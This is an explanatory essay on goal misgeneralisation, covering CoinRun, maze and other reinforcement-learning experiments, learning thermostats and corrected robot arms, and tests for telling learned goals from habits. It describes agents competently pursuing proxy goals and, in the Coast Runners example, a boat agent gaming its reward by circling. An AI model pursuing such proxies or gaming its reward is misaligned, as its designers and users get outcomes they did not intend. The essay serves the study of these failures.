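# Goal misgeneralisation from incidental feedback: how simple learning systems acquire unintended preferences

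## What is an unintended preference, and how can feedback create one?

Many machines now learn part of their behaviour from feedback, changing how they act in response to a score or a correction. An unintended preference is a stable tendency, learned from feedback, to choose some outcome over the one that the designer or user wanted. It usually forms because the two outcomes occurred together during learning, so feedback on one was also feedback on the other. In goal misgeneralisation, the best-studied form of the problem, a system stays skilful in new situations but uses its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

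The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game, with a reward for reaching the coin, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The network still got past the obstacles, but it ran to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin.

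The network here is a *learner*, which is any system whose behaviour changes with feedback, from a thermostat to a neural network. Its *policy* is the rule, learned or fixed, by which it chooses an action in each situation. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, and the *intended goal* is what the designer wanted the learner to pursue, in this case getting the coin. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the learner was trained on and how often each one came up. Koch and colleagues used 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

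That regularity made the right-hand end a *proxy*, a feature or outcome that accompanied the intended goal in training but need not accompany it elsewhere. A level with the coin on a ledge halfway along is a *separating case*, because the proxy and the intended goal require different actions there. Training contained no such levels. *Preference* here means a stable tendency to choose one outcome over another when both are available, and it implies no feeling or awareness. An agent that could easily reach the coin but runs past it in level after level prefers the end of the level in this sense, though formal criteria for ascribing a goal to a system require more.

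### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the method behind the game agent, the learner repeatedly observes its situation, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* describes the problem similarly. The agent starts with a list of possible states and actions, and has to work out what to do from its observations and rewards.

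The reward is a function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. The learner receives only the function's values at the steps it takes. Suppose *R* gives one point for touching the coin and *R*′ gives one point for reaching the end of the level. The two functions give the same rewards on the training levels, so the rewards alone cannot make the adjustment step favour one over the other. They differ on a level with the coin halfway along, but the learner never encountered such a level in training. The learner's own biases therefore determine which one it favours. One of these biases is *salience*, how readily a given learner picks up a given feature, which acts as a learning rate for that feature.

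A thermostat that learns from its user goes through the same loop more slowly. It observes the time and temperature, heats or cools the house according to its schedule, and updates that schedule depending on whether someone corrects it by turning the dial. Google's help page for its current model, *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, explains that the device learns from the user's temperature adjustments and may then change a preset temperature, move a scheduled event to a different time or add a new one.

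The likeness is structural. A turn of the dial shows which setting the person wanted at that moment, whereas a reward only grades what the learner did. The two kinds of machine also need not share an algorithm. Yang and Newman (2013) noted in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* that the maker of the original Nest gave no details of how the device built its schedule. But some building controllers do use reinforcement learning. Dalamagkidis and colleagues (2007) developed one that received penalties for thermal discomfort, energy use and poor indoor air. It could also take occupants' complaints as an intermittent discomfort signal, on the assumption that people complain only when they are uncomfortable. The controller would therefore treat a complaint made for some other reason as information about the temperature.

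### Three ways feedback can be incidental

*Incidental feedback* is reward or correction that unintentionally strengthens a response to something other than the intended goal. This can happen when a feature always accompanies the rewarded outcome, when a reward follows an irrelevant action by chance, or when a machine treats a person's act as an instruction the person didn't mean to give.

The coin game went wrong because the intended goal was always accompanied by something else in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an even simpler example, a thought experiment about an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A reward of 1 for reaching anything red would have produced exactly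 the same training. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors or to the red objects, and we can't tell which from its perfect training record.

More training of the same kind does not help. A million more mazes with red doors would fit both readings equally well, whereas a single blue door would count against one of them. Hubinger and colleagues add a counting argument that when the training environment cannot distinguish between many objectives, most of those that fit will be wrong, because only one is the intended objective. This is a good reason not to take for granted that a learner has acquired the intended goal, but it is a weaker guide to what a particular learner will do, since learners do not draw at random from the objectives that fit.

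A preference can also arise from coincidence. Suppose the game character happens to hop twice just before it touches the coin. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms make the actions that preceded a reward more probable, so they would reinforce the hops along with the running that mattered. (Working out which earlier action earned a later reward is called the credit assignment problem.) More experience usually corrects this kind of error, because over thousands of attempts hops will also precede falls and misses, and their apparent value averages out. The error can persist if data are scarce, or if the learner already hops so often that a hop comes before nearly every reward. Data are normally scarce for a household device, which may get only a handful of corrections in a day.

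The misread act is the most familiar of the three to anyone who has lived with a "smart" appliance. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest thermostat. One man's family turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was staying with them and disliked hot weather. "Once you turn it down, then it learns that," he complained, and the thermostat then treated the lower setting as one the household would want every day. It had recorded the act correctly but had no access to the reason for it. According to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*, similar adjustments a couple of days in a row are enough for Auto-Schedule to create a matching set point, so a guest staying for a long weekend could cause the same problem.

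Robots that learn from physical corrections can have a finer-grained version of the same problem. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee to a table while a person sits nearby. The researchers model what the person wants from the task as a weighted sum of features, *θ* · *φ*, where *φ* measures aspects of the task, such as how upright the mug is and how close it is to the table, and *θ* holds the weight the person gives to each. The robot estimates *θ* from the person's pushes. Suppose the person pushes the arm down because it carries the mug too high, and the push also tilts the mug. If the robot treats every aspect of the push as deliberate, it will revise its weights for both height and tilt. Losey and colleagues call this "unintended learning" and report that noisy corrections produced it.

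The robot's list of features may also leave out what the person is trying to correct. The robot can then change only the weights on the features it does have. The experiments in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) deliberately created this situation by varying which features the robot had available when it processed people's recorded pushes. Robots that learned indiscriminately from every push changed their weights appreciably even when those features explained the push badly.

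A machine may infer more from a correction than the correction supports, even when it is clean and deliberate. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treat a correction only as the comparison *V*(corrected path) > *V*(planned path), where *V* is the value the person places on each path. The corrected path may just be an acceptable way out of a bad position, not what the person would have chosen from the start. On 876 corrections from 120 people, these comparisons were still particularly effective for inferring the person's goal. A correction becomes incidental feedback when the machine goes beyond the comparison and treats the new path, or the new temperature, as what the person generally wants.

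### Goal misgeneralisation, capability failure and reward misspecification

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy. Both the game agent and the thermostat fit this description. After the daughter leaves, the thermostat heats and cools the house as competently as before, but it still holds the temperature that suited her. Koch and colleagues list three conditions that the failure plausibly requires: training varied enough to produce skills that carry over, a proxy that roughly tracks the reward in training, and a new situation in which it no longer does. A learner that meets all three might still have picked up the intended goal.

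A *capability failure* is a more ordinary breakdown, in which the agent's skills stop working. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 version of the coin study, Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrated this in the same game by changing the contrast of the images the agent received. If the agent then gets stuck or runs into an enemy, that does not reveal a preference.

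*Reward misspecification* means that the reward favours the wrong outcome, even in training. If the designer of the coin game had rewarded the agent for every step to the right, hoping to speed up learning, the agent would have run past a misplaced coin, just as the real one did, and received a high reward for it. DeepMind (2020) describes a real case in Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, but this made going round in circles the policy with the highest reward.

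| Failure | What happens in the coin game | Skills | Score on the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Altered contrast; the agent gets stuck or dies | Lost | Low |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Reward for the coin; the agent runs past it to the end | Kept | Low |
| Reward misspecification | Reward for each step right (hypothetical); the agent runs past the coin | Kept | High |

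The last two rows describe identical behaviour, so someone watching the screen could not tell them apart. Koch and colleagues explain in a footnote to the later version of their paper that scoring the behaviour with the reward function used in training distinguishes the two cases. The unwanted behaviour scores high if the reward was misspecified and low under goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a formal test for a bad reward: a written reward is "hackable" if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. A reward for each step to the right fails that test, since it ranks running past the coin above stopping to collect it. The same paper observes that the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't specify how low the reward has to fall, so where to draw that boundary remains a matter of judgement.

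Scoring is harder when the reward was a person's reaction rather than a formula. For a system whose answers people had graded, the forum post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* proposes asking how the graders would have reacted if the system had behaved properly. If they would have preferred the proper behaviour, the feedback was sound and the system misgeneralised. Otherwise the fault lay in the feedback. For the thermostat, the question is whether the father would have turned the dial down on a day when his daughter was not there. He would not have, so the case counts as misgeneralisation. According to the post, such counterfactual questions will probably get harder to answer as systems become more complicated.

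The game agent failed by the standard of the intended goal, and a learning algorithm can work flawlessly and still produce this kind of failure. One could object that the agent made no mistake, because the coin and the end of the level were indistinguishable in training and there was no reason to expect it to choose the coin. Koch and colleagues accept that the two were indistinguishable, but reply that this is what makes the problem hard, which seems right.

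They also argue that goal misgeneralisation is potentially more dangerous than incompetence in a new situation, because incompetence limits the harm an agent can do, while an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can do arbitrarily great harm. How much this matters depends on how capable the learner is. Their example of a limited failure, a self-driving car that does not brake, is already serious. With a thermostat, incompetence could easily be the worse failure, since a controller that stops working in January may lead to burst pipes, while a wrong schedule means a chilly evening.

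### Where the idea came from

Public discussion of the problem goes back at least to 2016, often with biological evolution as the analogy. Hubinger and colleagues treated it systematically in 2019, but only for learned systems that search internally for actions that score well on some objective of their own. They used the term *proxy alignment* for cases where that internal objective is a stand-in for the training objective. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but once it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil.

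The 2021 coin study reported what it called the first explicit empirical demonstrations of the problem, which it named "objective robustness failure". It did not require the agent to carry out an internal search, only that describing the agent as pursuing an objective helped to predict its behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, proposed the name "goal misgeneralisation", and the 2022 version adopted it, partly to prevent confusion with reward misspecification. In October 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization* presented the problem as a robustness failure of learning algorithms in general, one that can occur even when the designer's specification is correct. A companion article, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), explained in plain language that the system's capabilities generalise successfully but its goal does not.

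The term has since entered official use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists goal misgeneralisation beside "goal misspecification" as a way for AI systems to become misaligned, and cites the coin experiment. It says the agent returns to where the coin used to be, a slightly different account from Koch and colleagues', in which the agent heads for the end of the level. The difference matters because the coin's old position, the end of the level and rightward movement are separate proxies that coincided in the training set. Research has meanwhile moved towards prediction. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how well an agent's training history can predict which goal it will pursue in new situations.

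## What have experiments with small reinforcement-learning agents shown?

In the first experiments on goal misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent in a game where some feature regularly accompanied reward, then changed the game so that the feature no longer accompanied reward, and watched what the agent did. Koch and colleagues published the first set in 2021 and extended it in 2022. *Goal Misgeneralization* added several more, including one from an existing project whose designers had not intended to produce the problem.

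| Environment | Intended goal | Change from training | Learned goal | Skill the agent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Coin in a random place, no longer at the right-hand end | Move right | Getting past obstacles and enemies |
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Cheese in a random place, no longer in the top right corner | Reach the top right corner | Finding a way through new mazes |
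| Maze with a yellow line | Reach the line | A red line and a yellow gem replace the yellow line | Reach the yellow object | Finding a way through new mazes |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Keys plentiful, no longer scarce | Collect keys | Finding keys and opening chests |
| Spheres with a partner | Visit the spheres in the right order | The partner leads the wrong way | Follow the partner | Crossing the terrain, copying a route |
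| Monsters and apples | Collect apples, avoid monsters | Episodes last long enough for the monsters to disappear | Collect shields as well as apples | Collecting things, dodging monsters |
| Trees | Harvest sustainably | The agent's own harvesting makes trees scarce | Chop as fast as possible | Chopping trees |

### Coins, mazes and keys

Koch and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games. Procgen generates its levels by computer, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. The agents received only the pixels on the screen, and each trained for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

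In CoinRun, the researchers counted capability failures, in which the character died or got stuck, separately from goal failures, in which it missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and tested them all with the coin always placed randomly. Goal failures became rarer as the random share rose, with a large drop at just 2%. This is encouraging, but 2% of 100,000 training levels is about 2,000 levels in which going for the coin could be told apart from going to the end, far more cases of this kind than a household device is likely to encounter.

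When the agent does collect the coin, its goal is harder to infer, because a character running to the right will bump into many coins on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the small difference came from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. They also found a level where the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind the agent.

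Their paper promotes a proprietary remedy, so they had some reason to want the standard agent to do badly. But *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication that used a different training algorithm and found similar results. It averaged over ten random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights). Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward in the altered game when the coin was invisible as when it was visible. An agent that was looking for the coin should have done worse when it was invisible. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level, so training did not have to cover every position used in the test.

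The first maze game gave much the same result as CoinRun. The agent trained with a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when Koch and colleagues moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They suspected that the agents in both games had learned to follow position rather than the object because position allows a simpler rule for choosing actions. In the second maze game, they therefore placed the goal object randomly throughout training, so that the agent had to rely on what the object looked like. In the 2022 version, the object was a yellow line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

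This choice counts as misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things. In the cheese and coin experiments, most people have a firm opinion about what the designer meant, but here the designer could have meant either.

The keys-and-chests game tested a less perfect proxy. The agent moves around a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that rushed after every key would do well. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

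Koch and colleagues suggest that keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. Unlike in CoinRun, the training rewards did distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, since picking up a key earned no reward by itself. But an agent that pursued keys too much lost very little reward as long as keys were scarce.

### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

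The CoinRun agent went to the end of the level, but it could have learned either to head for the end wall or simply to move right. In the 2022 version of their study, Koch and colleagues tried to determine what it had learned by examining two parts of the agent separately. The *actor* chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation, and during training these estimates help determine which of the actor's choices become more likely. After training, the actor can play without the critic.

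The researchers first gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin and some without. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had learned to value the end of the level, and maps of which pixels affected its estimates showed that the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin.

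Koch and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. If the actor had been steering the character towards positions the critic rated highly, the character would have stopped at the wall or returned to it after passing through. Instead, it kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. In the episode they show in detail, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, but the character did not stay there.

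The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, even though they shared the network that processed the image. Koch and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The experiment is also evidence against the account in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since an agent heading for the coin's old position would have stopped before the wall.

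Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have expected it to stay at the wall. Koch and colleagues add that goal misgeneralisation could occur even if the critic had learned the correct values, since the actor might still have learned something else. They counted 114 passages through the wall, but this does not show how often a newly trained agent would have the same split.

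### A misleading partner, useless shields and vanishing trees

The partner example in *Goal Misgeneralization* uses an agent that another team had developed to study how agents learn from each other. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. In training, the agent often had a scripted bot as a partner, which visited the spheres in the right order and could disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after it had gone. No reward depended on following the bot, although training included a side task of predicting where it was.

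The researchers then swapped the expert partner for an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, was penalised repeatedly and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. It still got around obstacles as well as before. Its input included its past reward, so it also had the information it needed to notice the problem. Ideally it would have followed the anti-expert to the first couple of spheres, registered the penalty and started to explore by itself. But its training partners had always known the way, so it had never had occasion to learn that it should stop following a partner after a penalty.

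For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck in one place. This capability failure did much less harm than competently following a bad guide. In this world, following a bad guide competently brings a heavily negative reward, while doing nothing or wandering at random usually brings 0 or 1. This gives some experimental support to the argument that a skilful agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than a broken one, at least in a world that punishes wrong choices more than inaction.

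In one experiment, only the length of the game changed between training and testing. The agent moves around a small grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone. In episodes of 25 steps, there are almost always monsters left. Agents trained on episodes this short and then tested for 200 steps kept collecting shields after they had destroyed the monsters, and so got fewer apples.

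Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on the full 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields only about as often as a random agent would. The researchers ran ten seeds for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and tested the other eight.

The misplaced preference was also a matter of degree. The agents trained on short games still ate apples, and *Goal Misgeneralization* places their goal in the middle of a spectrum between wanting shields only when there are monsters and wanting them always. As with the keys, the feedback contained the relevant information, because apples earned points in training and shields never did. But wanting too many shields lost the agents few points in a short game. A proxy can therefore survive training without perfectly matching the intended goal, provided that the difference rarely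 loses many points.

The tree-chopping agent differs from all the others in that it never stops learning, and no separate test follows its training. It gets a point for each tree it chops on a grid that holds up to ten. The chance that a new tree appears at a given step depends on the number *n* that are still standing:

*r* = max(*r*<sub>min</sub>, *r*<sub>max</sub> × log(1 + *n*) / log(1 + *n*<sub>max</sub>))

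In the main experiment, *r*<sub>max</sub> was 0.3, *n*<sub>max</sub> was 10 and *r*<sub>min</sub> was one in a million. With nine trees standing, the chance of a new one is about 29% per step. With one tree it is still nearly 9%, but with none it falls to one in a million, so the last tree is worth far more standing than chopped.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so trees were plentiful and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Its experience so far was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As it improved, it cleared most of its worlds and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to harvest only when at least seven trees remained. In a variant where cleared worlds never regrew, its reward never recovered.

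The tree-harvesting agent is the least convincing of these examples. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* requires the learner to be capable of pursuing the intended goal, meaning that a little extra tuning would bring the behaviour out. The agent took a long time to learn to harvest sustainably, so it may not yet have known how, although the delay does not settle the matter because a world without trees offers very little to learn from. The example is better evidence that a learner can create its own new situation. The agent's growing skill took it out of the conditions in which its goal had worked, without anyone changing the environment.

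### The same training can produce different preferences

Most of these studies describe what a typical trained agent did, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much agents differ from each other. They trained more than 1,000 agents, mostly in groups of 100 that differed only in the random seed, and tested them over more than 10 million episodes.

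Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with the maze in which the agent had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from trials in which the agent could not see the line. For this reason, they call the original result "relatively weak".

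Their own version used small mazes with no dead ends and redrawn objects that were visible in the shrunken image. It cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, which made so many runs possible. To check that the agents kept their skills, they measured how long each one took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. They found that an agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

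Consistent with the original result, most of 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, although several equally skilful agents had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the way computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow has high values in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and the training rewards do not favour any of these. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. One that relies on the green grid can detect both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these are the agents that chose the green line, but since they could also detect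 the gem, shape presumably influenced the choice too.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the colour-grid explanation by offering agents a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between these lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in their preferences between the yellow gem and the red line (*R*² = 0.56). This is decent support for the explanation, though weaker than they had expected. The explanation also doesn't fit the results for agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid. Those agents should have had no such ambiguity to resolve, but they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this.

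Many of these agents had learned something closer to "go to whatever has high values in the green colour channel" than to "prefer yellow". Few people would think of this proxy, because human vision gives no direct access to separate colour channels. A designer who lists possible proxies in advance may therefore miss the one the learner has found.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found rare cases when they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed. Exactly one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than a random one when the lines were pure red, green or blue. With so many agents and tests, some odd results will occur by chance, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think one of theirs, an agent with slightly circular preferences, is probably a statistical artefact. But a strong preference over 1,000 levels is hard to explain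 by chance. Even after testing one trained agent thoroughly, a developer could get an agent with a different preference by running the same code again.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its 108 maze agents also had coherent preferences among unfamiliar objects, but that shape influenced those preferences more than colour did. One caveat is that each agent came from a single seed.

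*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an apparent preference may be only a stage in training. The researchers trained an agent to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. It went directly to the cheese only in the last phase. If training had stopped in the middle phase, the result would have been very like the corner-seeking agent of 2021, even though the cheese was away from the corner in well over half the episodes.

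So training on cases that separate a proxy from the intended goal can remove the proxy, but not necessarily at once. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses the harder situation where such cases are rare, and proposes choosing training levels in a way that gives them more weight.

### Possibility and frequency

These experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but they give almost no information about how often it does. In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, and Koch and colleagues moved it at test time to induce the failure. For the first maze game they also altered the training levels so that the cheese was always in one corner. *Goal Misgeneralization* acknowledges that many of its examples were built to display the failure and so reveal little about how likely it is. The experiment with the misleading partner is a partial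 exception, because the agent and its training came from a project with another purpose, but the researchers still had to think of the anti-expert.

The 89% for the yellow gem is the rate at which the agent chose it over another object in a test designed to force that choice. It is not an estimate of how many reinforcement-learning agents acquire unintended goals, and repeating the test in the same maze would not make it one. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests a more informative study, which would take the features that happen to stay constant in a training environment, vary them one at a time, and count how many of these changes lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

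The closest experiment so far is a large study of Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on 17 unmodified games and tested them on about 30 variations, most of them meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In one variation, the cars stand still on the road the player has to cross. In another, the protective shields in Space Invaders are a few pixels further to the right. Every type of agent scored significantly lower on the variations overall, although one type still did better than human experts on average. In a parallel study, 128 human players coped far better with such changes.

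Nobody had planted a proxy in these games, so the results suggest that agents often come to depend on incidental features. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to use it. When Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still while the ball was travelling towards the agent, the agent played worse.

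But an agent can depend on an incidental feature without pursuing it. The Pong agent's goal is presumably still to return the ball, but it has lost a means of locating it, so this is a capability failure in the sense used here. The coin agent could still reach the coin but went elsewhere. Either kind of failure can lower the score, so estimating how common goal misgeneralisation is would also require recording what the agent did with its remaining skills after each change to a game.

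## How can a learned preference be told from a habit or a lack of skill?

An agent runs to the right along an empty corridor, passes beneath a coin on a ledge and stops at the far wall. Three explanations fit this behaviour. The agent may have learned to seek the wall. It may have learned only to press the "right" button, and stopped because the wall blocked it. Or it may never have learned to climb, so it could not have reached the coin whatever its goal was.

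Langosco and colleagues tested a CoinRun agent with a permeable end wall. The agent ran straight through, so it was not seeking the wall. It could have been trying to get as far right as possible, or just pressing the button that moves it right. To tell which, a tester needs a level where the agent must first move in another direction to get further right.

### The detour test

Suppose a barrier now blocks the corridor, and the only way past it is to go back to the left and climb a ladder. An agent with a habit of pressing "right" will push against the barrier until time runs out, while one that seeks the right-hand end will turn back, climb the ladder and carry on.

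An agent can get stuck at a detour even if it is seeking the right-hand end, because it doesn't know how to use a ladder, so the tester should build the detour from moves that the agent makes competently elsewhere. An agent can also get round many barriers without any goal, by following a rule such as "when there is a wall in front, turn". The tester should therefore vary the detours, so that the way round is sometimes up, sometimes down and sometimes a long way back, because a fixed rule for turning will fail on some of them.

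In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) gives a general reason for wanting this variety. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. Because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, saying that the animal wants food explains nothing further. That explanation is justified only if the animal makes different movements in different situations, and all they have in common is that they tend to bring it food. Bennett calls this the "unity condition". Variety also helps to establish what the goal is. If a monkey's warning cry always sends its companions up a tree, we can't tell whether it wants them to climb or to believe that a leopard is near. We would need cases in which the cry leads them to do something else that makes sense when a leopard is near.

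By this standard, the maze agent that went to the top right corner is a better example of a learned goal than the CoinRun agent. The route to the corner differs from maze to maze and often leads away from the corner for a while, so no fixed sequence of moves would work. The CoinRun agent jumped over obstacles, but a reactive rule could produce those jumps.

### Comparing an agent with a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) approaches this question by calculating which of two kinds of description better predicts what a system did. The system can be described as a *device*, using a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, or as an *agent*, using what it is trying to maximise.

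Orseau and colleagues' test system moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on what is in front of it (six possibilities) and on its last move (four possibilities). That makes 24 contexts with a choice of four moves in each, or about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rules. An agent's goal is one of the four balloons. Orseau and colleagues work out the best moves towards each balloon from every position, and assume that the agent makes a best move most of the time, with an unknown error rate. They then average the probability of the observed path over all the devices, and separately over all the agents, and apply Bayes' rule, starting from even odds.

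The model classified a system that ran in circles as a device. It also classified a system that followed the walls as a device, although an observer might say that the system wanted to avoid them. It classified a system that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 900 to 1. A system that took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36 also counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. A system that changed its target midway counted as an agent only if the model allowed agents to switch goals.

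The same formulas can be worked by hand for the run along the corridor. Suppose the system moves right ten times, with empty floor ahead each time, and one of the four possible goals lies in that direction. The agent description gives this run a probability of about 1/44, which is 1/4 for the goal times 1/11 for making the best move ten times out of ten when the error rate is unknown. The device description gives it 1/286, because at the start it treats all four moves as equally likely. The run therefore favours an agent by 6.5 to 1. But if there are 40 possible goals and still only one to the right, the agent's figure falls to 1/440, below the device's. The result for an unobstructed run therefore depends heavily on which goals the observer thought possible. Varied detours are better evidence. If the system turns up at one barrier and down at the next, the device description predicts each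 turn poorly, because it treats both barriers as the same context.

Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on this comparison. Write *τ* for the path the system takes, *R* for a possible reward function, *d* for a possible device, and *η* for the weight that the observer gives each of them in advance. Then

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ* | *R*) *η*<sub>agt</sub>(*R*)

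*p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ* | *d*) *η*<sub>dev</sub>(*d*)

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and *p*<sub>agt</sub> is greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub> on average over the paths it takes there. The individual terms *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ* | *R*) *η*<sub>agt</sub>(*R*) also indicate which goal the agent seems to have, since the most likely goals contribute most to the sum that gives *p*<sub>agt</sub>.

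To check the definition, they computed both quantities for four kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | −log *p*<sub>agt</sub> | −log *p*<sub>dev</sub> | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
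| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The policy with the wrong goal and the policy with the right one are both classified as agents, and only the reward distinguishes them. Langosco and colleagues wrote these behaviours by hand, so the result shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not how it would classify a trained network. They acknowledge that sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in a large environment. The evidence for the original test is similarly narrow, since Orseau and colleagues tried it only in small grid worlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out.

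### Checking for the missing skill

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* applies to any kind of learner and needs no probability model. A learner is *capable* of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the learner is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead of the intended one. The learner need not represent that other goal internally or "desire" it.

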